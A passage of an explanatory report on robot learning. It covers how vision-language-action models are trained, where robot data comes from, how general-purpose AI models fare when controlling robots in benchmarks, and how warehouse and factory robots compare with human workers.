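Diffusion is closely related. In the Toyota version, the network learns to recognise the noise itself:

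$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \left\| \varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_\theta(O, A + \varepsilon_k, k) \right\|^2$$

Here $O$ contains the robot's observations and the instruction, $k$ sets the amount of noise, $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise the program added to the demonstrated chunk $A$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. To produce a movement, the model starts with noise and, over several steps, removes the noise it estimates.

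Ten passes through an action expert at 5 milliseconds each take 50 milliseconds, while generating 350 tokens takes 1.75 seconds. But web text contains no movements, so it can't train the action expert directly. Physical Intelligence combined both methods in π0.5, training it on action tokens first and adding a flow-matching action expert in a later stage.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

Tidying a kitchen takes dozens of short tasks, such as putting a cup in the sink, and the robot has to choose their order and notice when one has failed. Google DeepMind uses a separate model for this. The company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which presents the version released in November 2026, describes an "embodied reasoning" model that plans, a vision-language-action model that controls movement, and a smaller action model that runs on the robot's own hardware.

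*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains how the first two models worked together in the previous version. The reasoning model observes the room, chooses the next step, passes it to the action model and tracks progress until the step is complete. It can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu), the reasoning model can work with any vision-language-action model and use tools such as Google Search, for instance to look up whether a pan is dishwasher-safe.

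A planner can take a second to choose the next object, but the robot must react to a slipping cup within a fraction of a second. Large models also often run in a data centre, which adds a delay. The system in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first report on these models, had a backbone in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot. It took about a quarter of a second to turn camera pictures into movements, while the robot needed 50 commands a second. Each chunk of commands therefore had to contain at least 13, or the arm would have stopped until the next chunk arrived.

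Humanoids often need another layer of control because they can fall over. In *CLIFT*, an adapted version of Google DeepMind's on-device model sets target angles for the arms and hands, along with a walking speed and direction. A separate controller, trained with reinforcement learning, turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

Splitting the work between models can lose information, as it can between the modules of a driverless car. If the planner passes on only "put the cup in the sink", the action model gets no warning that the cup is cracked. One remedy is to pass on the larger model's internal numbers instead of a sentence, as *PhysBrain* (2025) does. Another is to use a single model for both jobs, as *DM0* (2026) does. That model can produce movements directly, or write out its reasoning first and base its movements on it. Writing takes time, so reasoning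 this way makes more sense before a new step than during a grasp.

A planner also can't make up for poor control. It can detect that the cup has fallen and trigger another attempt, but if the action model grips badly, the cup will probably fall again.

### Predicting pictures as well as movements

A vision-language-action model learns which movement follows from a scene, but its training doesn't require it to predict what the scene will look like afterwards. World-action models learn both. In the version that *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes, engineers apply the flow-matching objective twice, which in simplified form gives

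$$L = L_{\text{flow}}(A) + L_{\text{flow}}(Z)$$

where $A$ is the coming series of movements and $Z$ is a compressed representation of the pictures the cameras will take during them. The model might predict, for example, that a cup pushed at the rim will tip over. Any video shows what happens next, so footage without recorded robot commands can help to train the visual part.

Generating a complete picture can take more time than a robot has, so in some designs the action expert uses half-finished visual predictions and the model never finishes the picture. *Δ Flow Matching* also starts its model from the robot's recent observations and movements instead of random noise, and the model learns how they should change. An arm's next movement usually resembles its last one, so the model has less to work out.

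It isn't clear that predicting pictures produces better controllers. In a comparison reported by its developers, the vision-language-action model in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scored higher than every entry labelled a world-action model, and its robot training needed only 16 graphics chips and public data. But the entries also differed in training data and size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pictures.

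### Where the training data come from

People write text for their own reasons, but almost nobody records joint angles except to train a robot. The usual source of robot data is teleoperation, which takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's time for each hour recorded. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists how much data several well-known models were trained on. The last row comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

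| Model | Recorded movements used in pretraining |
|---|---|
| RT-1 (2022) | 130,000 episodes |
| OpenVLA (2024) | 970,000 episodes |
| π0 (2024) | About 10,000 hours |
| LingBot-VLA (2026) | About 20,000 hours |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | Over 100,000 hours |

An episode is one attempt at a task, so the first two rows can't be compared directly with the others. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours amount to more than 11 years, about a fifth of what Generalist had already gathered from wearable devices. A company paying teleoperators $30 an hour would have to spend about $26 billion on wages to match Goldberg's 100,000 years of text and pictures, before buying any robots.

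Hours are also a crude measure, because a thousand hours of folding the same shirt teach a robot little about other tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* similarly argues that robot recordings cover the physical world only sparsely. To combine recordings from different robots, some engineers convert all movements to a shared format, while others give the model a label for each robot body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced motion transfer, a method that helps a model learn from several kinds of robot at once. Parada reports that the next on-device model could adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

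Video of people at work is much cheaper than teleoperation, because it doesn't require a robot. *SALA* (2026) used 2,678 hours of first-person video alongside 888 hours of teleoperation. But a video of someone rinsing a cup contains no motor commands. Researchers can estimate the position of the person's hands and use that in place of the commands. Or they can train a network to summarise the change between two frames as a short code, called a latent action, and train the robot's model to predict these codes.

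*LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested how much such video helps a real robot. It kept the robot data fixed, varied the amount of human video and labelled the video in three ways. Each figure is the average success rate over three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

| Labels for the video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand motion | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
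| Latent actions, DreamDojo method | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| Latent actions, LAPT-Scale method | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

The rise from 55% to 85% is too large to be luck in 60 trials, but the eight-point gap between the two latent-action methods at 5,000 hours could be luck. Hand-motion labels lost all their benefit at 5,000 hours. With those labels, success at the cup task rose from 50% to 100% and then fell to 40% as more video was added. These swings suggest that training results were unpredictable, so this single drop doesn't prove that more video with hand-motion labels is harmful.

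*Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) argues that this kind of progress still depends on recordings in which someone has already connected what a robot senses to what it should do. *LAPT-Scale* is consistent with that, since all its policies also trained on robot data. Human video reduced the robot data needed for a given result but didn't replace it.

Simulation can also supply the correct commands, but it reproduces physical contact poorly, so it is not a full substitute either. Only 45 of the 1,695 hours in the Toyota training data came from simulation.

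### What pretraining adds

Companies usually demonstrate a pretrained robot without showing how well it would have done with no pretraining. The Toyota researchers made that comparison. They pretrained a policy on 1,695 hours of demonstrations, including 545 hours of their own that covered 532 tasks. For each test task, they fine-tuned this policy on demonstrations of that task and trained a second policy from scratch on the same demonstrations.

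The comparison involved 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. On the real robots, each policy had 50 trials per task in each set of conditions, which is more than many robot studies run. A policy with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 36% and 64% in 50 trials, but between 28% and 72% in 20. The people who scored the trials didn't know which policy they were watching, and the policies ran in random order. To start every policy from the same position, staff laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera view and moved the objects until the two matched.

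Pretraining helped overall, both on tasks in the pretraining data and on new ones. The new real-world tasks were long. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from its sheath, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. Compared with a policy trained from scratch, the pretrained policy had a clearly higher success rate on two of the five new tasks and completed clearly more of the steps on four. The policy trained from scratch never succeeded in setting a breakfast table, and even with all the demonstrations it completed less of the task than the pretrained policy did with 15% of them. Overall, pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to five.

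Pretraining also helped more in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the pretrained policies were clearly better on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on ten of 16 when the researchers changed things like lighting, colours and camera positions.

Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained policy had no clear advantage over policies trained from scratch for a single task. It could do some of the tasks in its training data, but in eight comparisons on real robots it did worse than the single-task policy in three and about the same in five. Even after fine-tuning, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 simulated trials of turning a cup upside down. The researchers later found that a coding error had incorrectly scaled some of the pretraining data. When they repeated a small part of the experiment without the error, the policy did slightly better in unfamiliar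 conditions, so the error probably made pretraining look less helpful than it is.

The researchers designed the tasks to be hard enough that policies would fail about half the time, so the success rates don't measure how capable robots are. The Toyota policies used fairly small networks to interpret pictures and text instead of a full vision-language model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the value of varied robot data, but it provides little evidence about the value of knowledge from the web.

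In *ScaleVLA* (2026), enlarging the pretrained backbone from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 39.4% to 77.4%, with five demonstrations per task. The gap between the small and large backbones generally narrowed as the number of demonstrations increased. A large backbone can therefore substitute for some robot data, but no household robot can carry the hardware needed to hold one this size. At two bytes per parameter, 552 billion parameters take up 1.1 terabytes, which is about the memory of eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips.

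Studies differ on whether adding web data to robot training helps. When Physical Intelligence removed it from π0.5's training, the robot had more trouble with objects absent from the robot data, but the change in overall success was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the data from other robots and other places hurt performance in unfamiliar homes. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) compared 89 policies and found that both vision-language data and data from other robots improved performance in unfamiliar conditions. These results are compatible if web data mainly helps a robot recognise things, because its effect would then depend on how many new objects a test includes.

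Two studies suggest that more robot data continues to help. In the Toyota study, with 15% of the demonstrations available for fine-tuning, performance in simulation improved each time the researchers enlarged the pretraining set. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), which describes LingBot-VLA, reports a similar result on real robots with much more data. Success rose consistently as pretraining increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. This is encouraging for companies that can afford to collect more data, but the range covers fewer than three doublings, and success rates could still level off well short of the reliability that paid work requires.

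### Learning from the robot's own trials

A policy that only imitates people also learns their hesitations, and it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence addressed both problems in π*0.6, which it introduced in November 2025. The method has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person can take over when it is about to fail, and the system records the correction along with everything else.
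2. Someone marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns from these records to estimate how far the robot is from success at any moment.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with a label that shows whether each movement turned out better or worse than the second network had estimated.

The label depends on a quantity called the advantage:

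$$\text{Adv}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the second network's estimate of the total future score from the situation $o_t$, $r_i$ is the score at time step $i$, and $N$ is the number of steps considered. Suppose each step subtracts one point, so that quicker success scores higher. The estimate at the start is −200, which means an estimated 200 steps remain. Fifty steps later, with the cup firmly in the gripper, it is −120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so these movements saved 30 steps. If the cup had slipped and the later estimate were −210, the advantage would be −60.

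The policy learns what both better and worse movements look like, and engineers give it the "better" label when the robot is in use. This lets it learn from failed attempts, which would teach the robot to fail if it simply imitated them. The policy also learns from the corrections how to recover from its own errors. Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled the work completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks.

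Standard reinforcement learning is harder to apply to flow-matching models because it raises the probability of movements that scored well, and these models don't provide a simple probability for the movements they produce. *π_RL* solves this by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the steps that turn noise into a movement, so that a program can calculate the probability of each step. The training took place mainly in simulation, where many copies of a robot can practise at once.

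A real robot has to practise in real time, and someone or something must return the cup to the table after each attempt. If each trial takes two minutes, including the reset, a robot that fails 10% of the time fails about once every 20 minutes, while one that fails 0.1% of the time fails about once every 33 hours. As a robot becomes more reliable, it therefore takes longer to collect the mistakes it still needs to learn from, unless a company has many robots at work.

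## What general-purpose frontier models can do when given physical jobs

Robot recordings are slow and expensive to collect, so it would matter a great deal if models not built for robots could do physical work. Such a model can control a machine directly by writing code or sending commands, plan for a separate controller, or instruct a person who does the work by hand. By late 2026 the best general-purpose models beat specialised robot models on some tests, but they were slow and still failed at chores such as loading a dishwasher.

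### A language model in charge of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which frontier models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked as a coding agent, able to write programs, run them and look at the results. For each of ten tasks, it had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Every scored attempt started from the same files, so the model could not carry over anything it learned from one attempt to the next.

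OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the melody | Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on a cart | Astra: 10 of 10 |
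| Walking | The robot reaches a goal without moving a package | Every model, every time |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack | 5 dishes in 90 episodes, all models together |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got a single piece in |

The other four tasks were making a checkmating move on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. If all ten walks count as successes, Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at the first four tasks in the table and in 21 of 60 attempts at the rest. At most five of those 21 successes can have involved dishes, so it succeeded in roughly half of its attempts at the remaining four tasks.

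These models can explain in detail how to load a dishwasher, so the failures probably have little to do with understanding the job. An abacus bead slides along a rod and stays where the finger leaves it, whereas a shirt changes shape whenever the hand moves, and a plate has to go between the prongs of a rack at the right angle. Simulators reproduce contact poorly, so success rates with a real dishwasher could be quite different. But people put dishes into racks almost without fail, and no plausible correction for the simulator would raise the models' success rates to that level.

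### Why code works better than moving each joint

A general-purpose model's success with a robot depends heavily on which commands it can give. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic with twelve models. In some tests, the model had to set the force of each motor. In others, it wrote a control program, trained a policy, or directed a policy that engineers had already trained.

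Keeping a legged robot upright required about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model generated a command, so that speed would not limit its performance. Even with these pauses, most models did badly at direct control.

A model can avoid the delay by writing a control program, which then reads the sensors and corrects the motors many times a second without waiting for the model. Several models wrote programs that kept a robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. None could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. When given a walking policy that someone else had trained, the model only had to choose a speed and a direction, and it could complete simple navigation tasks.

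Delays matter less with a fixed robot arm, since it doesn't fall over while the model computes its next move. But when models had to move a simulated arm one small step at a time through 40 kitchen tasks, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 11 of 200 trials, or 5.5%. Many models never succeeded. Newer models almost always made some progress towards the goal, but they seldom grasped the object.

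A simple tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The model could place a red cross on the picture from the gripper's camera, and the tool would report what was at that point and how far away it was. The model itself hadn't changed, so a low score can mean that a model lacks a measurement rather than an ability.

Code can also combine existing tools. The Decoder describes CaP-Agent0, an agent that breaks an instruction such as "take the elevator down" into smaller actions and writes programs to carry them out. Its programs matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. This result compares the agent with human programmers, so it doesn't show whether the robot worked as well as human hands.

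### GPT-6 Astra and real robot arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model in the humanoid test, on 3 September 2026. Within weeks people had connected it to robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra could specify exactly where a gripper should move, whereas earlier general-purpose models had mostly given instructions to a specialised model. Ordinary software then calculated the joint angles. An OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the result was good after five attempts.

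Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in repeated trials, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle takes more precision because the piece has to line up with its slot, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl. A person would feel the edge catch and shift the piece slightly, but Astra relied mainly on pictures and took seconds to respond to each one.

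Astra controlled a robot better from camera images than from text. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. When Astra steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control programs. When it instead read a text description and chose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. The menu was meant to simplify the job, but it also prevented Astra from making small corrections.

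The slowness is a serious limitation. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which the full system succeeded in 90% of instruction-following tasks. It made an average of 16.7 planning decisions and took 32.5 minutes, or about two minutes per decision. When the researchers withheld information about how far each movement had missed its target, success fell to 80% and the time rose to 58 minutes. A household robot that takes half an hour to do a simple tabletop task would be little use even if it always succeeded.

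Researchers disagree about whether faster models will replace specialised robot controllers. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow and reacted too poorly to sudden changes. Shen also objected that it is far too large to run on board. Even if Astra were faster, a robot would therefore still need a smaller model for times when its internet connection failed.

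General-purpose models have overtaken specialised ones in at least one ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked general-purpose models first and second in its index of robot control in November 2026. It also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, so even the top-ranked model is far from outperforming a person.

### Planning for a separate controller

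Planning is the oldest of these jobs. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model divided a task such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag and going to the spill. The model's general knowledge helped it choose the rag over a placemat, but other software had to move the robot. Robotics companies still use general-purpose models this way. Epoch AI notes that Figure has connected its humanoids to OpenAI's models for planning, and that Elon Musk has said Grok, his AI company's chatbot, will be the coordinating layer for Tesla's Optimus robot.

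*Butter-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, tests a model's planning without requiring it to grasp objects. The model controls a small wheeled robot and has to help deliver butter to someone. It can take photos, look at a gridded map, send the robot to coordinates, return it to its charger and exchange messages with people on Slack. Driving software handles the wheels. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models had the most trouble with routes with several stages and with understanding what the people around them expected.

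Those scores date from October 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. But they do show that the rest of the job isn't easy even when another system handles the movement. The planner still has to track where the robot is, detect whether the last step worked and wait when necessary.

A planner can also make a good controller worse. Berman and colleagues paired general-purpose models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that controls an arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general-purpose model, acting as planner, could accept, change or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

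The researchers then created three tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Some of the newer general-purpose models helped, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. A planner is therefore most useful when the controller is in an unfamiliar situation, but it has to recognise those situations, and it should usually not intervene when the controller is reliable.

### Whether better reasoning brings better spatial judgement

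General-purpose models got better at robotics without much training aimed at it. Anthropic attributes its models' gains in robotics to general improvement, and Astra became skilled with robot arms at the same time as it got much better at building 3D models of houses and machinery. Some of what models learn from text, images and code evidently carries over to physical space.

Part of the explanation is that newer models read images better. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera pictures with descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests they couldn't extract enough detail from the pictures. Newer ones did slightly worse, so they must have been using information in the pictures that the descriptions left out.

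Longer reasoning helped much less, and sometimes made models worse. Most did about as well with a small reasoning budget as with a large one. The clearest exception among the Claude models was Mythos Preview, whose score on 11 navigation tasks rose from 40 to 54 out of 100 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. A compass reading did help every model, which suggests that models often lost track of which way the robot was facing and could not reliably work it out by thinking longer.

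Trials with a real robot dog produced similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin ahead, concluded that it was safely to the left and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. Some failed to notice a turning, and others assumed they had already taken it.

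Practice helped in a limited way. In one task, a model had to write out every movement through an L-shaped hallway in advance, using a map. Mythos Preview did well after seeing one example. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs, so they had learned something closer to one route than a general method of planning routes. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports a similar weakness in models from earlier in 2026. They could solve simple block-building tasks but failed the hard ones, which required them to think of new ways to build something and test them.

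By October 2026, general-purpose models seemed to have more trouble handling objects than understanding space. In the simulated tests that Wallstreetcn describes, four leading models beat specialised robot policies at understanding spatial relations and following instructions. All four lost to a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but did not work out how to hold it, which most people would do without thinking. Its grip was awkward, but when told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

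Beating other robot software doesn't show that these models judge space better than people. People make mistakes too, so a comparison needs a measured human baseline. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes a test of drawing floor plans on which people score about 0.59, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. A model could make many errors on such a test and still outperform people, but that may not be true of placing a dish in a rack.

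### Helping people program a robot dog

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment Anthropic ran in August 2025 to test how much its model Claude could help people with an unfamiliar machine. Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Both teams had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then through their own software and finally with no human steering. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet.

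The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some incorrect advice online and gave up on the easiest method of connecting. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, without which the difference might have been larger.

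Once connected to the robot, however, the team without Claude was quicker to write a program for steering it and to plot its position. Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. People on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the software they had used, which suggests that help with a job may leave people knowing less about it.

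With only two teams, one talented or unlucky member could account for much of the gap. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. The result suggests that AI advice can help novices with unfamiliar equipment, but the factor of two is not a reliable estimate of how much.

Less than a year later, the model could do most of the work by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the total times were:

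| Who did the programming | Time |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

That is a large absolute advantage over novices at setting up a robot, though not necessarily over an experienced robotics engineer. The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People using the handheld controller could fetch it after some practice, because they saw the ball roll off course and adjusted the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers also wrote a program that fetched the ball without human steering, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

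### Instructing people who do the handwork

Most of the practical work in Project Fetch took place at a keyboard. Repairing a boiler or machining a part depends more on the hands, but a model could still help without controlling any machine. A worker could point a phone at the job, describe the problem and follow the model's instructions, which would supply knowledge that a novice lacks. Models lack touch and can't correct mistakes quickly, but the worker could deal with a slipping spanner unaided, so a ten-second wait for an answer would rarely matter.

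In 2025, the instructions that frontier models gave for physical work were often physically unsound. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher with machining experience, describes asking leading models to plan how to make a simple brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. Most misread the part's shape from pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the shape best but still produced a bad plan. The part was long and thin, so without support it could bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. The models overlooked this, and they also suggested ways of clamping the part that would not have worked.

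Newer models read images much better, which should reduce the first kind of mistake. The second kind may be harder to fix, because a plan can name every feature of a part correctly and still fail when the tool touches the metal. The cooking pot, from the autumn of 2026, is a mild example because a person would have ignored a bad suggestion about how to hold it. A novice at a lathe may not know which suggestions are bad.

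Good instruction could still change the market for physical work. Suppose a trained technician charges $60 for a one-hour repair. A novice who earns $25 an hour takes 90 minutes with a model's guidance, so the wages come to $37.50. If the novice fails one time in ten and the technician then does the repair, the average cost is $43.50. Leaving aside the cost of the model, the guided novice is cheaper if fewer than 37.5% of the repairs fail.

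If the novice also ruins a $500 component in one job out of 20, the average job costs $25 more, and the technician is cheaper again. Employers would therefore probably begin with jobs in which mistakes are easy to see and undo, such as assembling furniture or replacing a filter. Laws that reserve gas or electrical work for licensed people would keep novices out of some trades however good the guidance was.

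Some skills also can't be conveyed through a phone. An experienced mechanic can feel that a bolt is about to strip its thread but may not be able to describe the feeling, and the camera doesn't detect it. The model can warn the novice to stop when the bolt becomes stiff, but the novice still has to learn how stiff is too stiff. Guidance is likely to help most in jobs where the hard part is diagnosing the problem or remembering the procedure, and least in jobs that depend on touch.

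Where guidance does work, more people can do jobs that used to require training, and the technician's wage may fall even though no robot is doing the job. Robots would also have to compete with guided novices. In the example, a robot that did the repair for $50 would undercut the technician but not the novice with a phone.

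## How robots compare with people at handling objects and moving about

Robots designed and trained for a particular job do much better than a general-purpose model newly connected to a machine. Some handle warehouse goods at close to human speed, but most that do household chores still fail too often to be useful. Robots compete best with people at tasks that mainly involve moving, such as travelling along a hospital corridor or a race course.

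Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026. For each one they looked for the best robot, whatever its shape, and assigned the task to one of five stages.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
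| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot | Real work in a limited area | Taking a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production | Commercial work with proven value | Picking and placing varied goods, navigating underwater |

All three tasks that involve only moving about had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with one of the 11 that involve handling objects. The stages describe how close a task is to commercial use, so they compare robots with people only indirectly. The requirements also differ between tasks. A laundry robot could qualify even if it took ten times as long as a person, while a cooking robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which partly explains why cooking ranks so low.

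Rivière and Denain estimated that robots are three to ten times slower than people, but later results have made that estimate outdated for some tasks. There is still much less evidence that robots' skills transfer to new objects or places.

### Stowing and unloading in warehouses

Amazon keeps much of its stock in fabric shelving divided into small bins, with elastic bands across the front to stop goods falling out. To stow an item, a worker finds a bin with room, holds back the bands and squeezes the item in. Amazon's workers do this more than 14 billion times a year.

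*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's Vulcan robot does the same job. Cameras photograph the bins, and software predicts how much space the robot could make in each by pushing the contents aside. The software then matches a bin with one of up to 32 waiting items. One machine pulls back the bands while an arm brings the item, held between two paddles. The arm pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank, and small conveyor belts in the paddles feed the item into the gap.

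In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour and people averaged 243, so the robots were 8% slower. Amazon's target is 300, or one item every 12 seconds. The robot loses at least 12 seconds when the shelving has no suitable gap, so its pace depends on both finding a good match and how fast the arm moves.

The robots also have human help. A worker takes each item out of its crate, checks it for damage, sets aside anything unsuitable, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots. If each robot stows 224 items an hour, the three together stow 672, nearly three times as many as the worker could stow by hand. This comparison doesn't count the people who clear jams and stow what the robots can't. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Vulcan can handle about 75% of the items in Amazon's warehouses, and people handle the rest. The robots may reach near-human speed partly because people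 take the awkward items.

Vulcan had done over 500,000 stows when the paper appeared. Amazon's workers together do that many in about 19 minutes. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 by June 2025.

Stretch, the Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes, has an easier job in one respect. Boxes vary in weight, but they are stiff and have flat sides, and the robot doesn't have to fit them into a crowded space. It also doesn't tire. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At 500 boxes an hour, a robot with a 99% success rate would need help five times an hour, compared with once every two hours at 99.9%.

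### The parcel-sorting contest

In the February assessment, Figure's humanoid took about four times as long as an average worker to sort packages. Three months later, the company's newer robot, F.03, nearly beat a person in a ten-hour contest reported by ProPakistani (2026). Each contestant had to find the barcode, pick up the package and put it on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. An intern named Aime sorted 12,924 packages, averaging 2.79 seconds each, and the robot sorted 12,732, averaging 2.83 seconds. The robot took the lead around the fifth hour, when Aime went to the bathroom, but Aime regained it.

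Figure gave the robot's average in the earlier demonstration as about four seconds per package, so the new time is only about 30% shorter. A worker four times as fast as the old robot would need about one second per package, much less than Aime took. Either the February estimate of human speed was too high for this task, or Aime, an intern, was slow for a human sorter. The contest shows that the robot can match one inexperienced person, but it didn't test the robot against someone who sorts parcels for a living.

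The evidence of its endurance is better. Noqta (2026) describes a livestream in which three F.03 robots, working in shifts and charging themselves, sorted about 249,560 packages in 200 hours. That is one every 2.9 seconds, including any pauses when one robot took over from another. But the count doesn't measure how many packages ended up the right way round. At the 95% accuracy Figure claimed for its earlier demonstration, about 12,500 would have been wrong.

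Outside experts also pointed out that the task was narrow and that the robots sometimes paused or made errors, according to GoArgula AI News's (2026) summary of a Business Insider article. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, said the robots were still far from being fully autonomous warehouse workers.

### Connectors and car parts

Connecting cables is difficult for robots because a cable twists and sags as the gripper moves it. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, nevertheless uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Another robot that Rivière and Denain describe succeeded every time with four types of connector, but the connectors were rigid and each connection took 27 seconds. Both robots could reach the sockets easily. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, where there is little room for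 a hand and the camera's view is often blocked.

CATL's 99% success rate is impressive but may not be high enough for a factory. If a battery pack had ten connectors and the robot got each one right 99% of the time, about one pack in ten would need fixing.

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a comparable trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). They picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order needed on the line. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

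The trial tested whether a humanoid could find and grasp the right part in a jumble, and whether it could do so in a working factory. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line, after a few weeks of extra training (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026). This is modest evidence that the skill transfers to a new place, though with the same kind of part.

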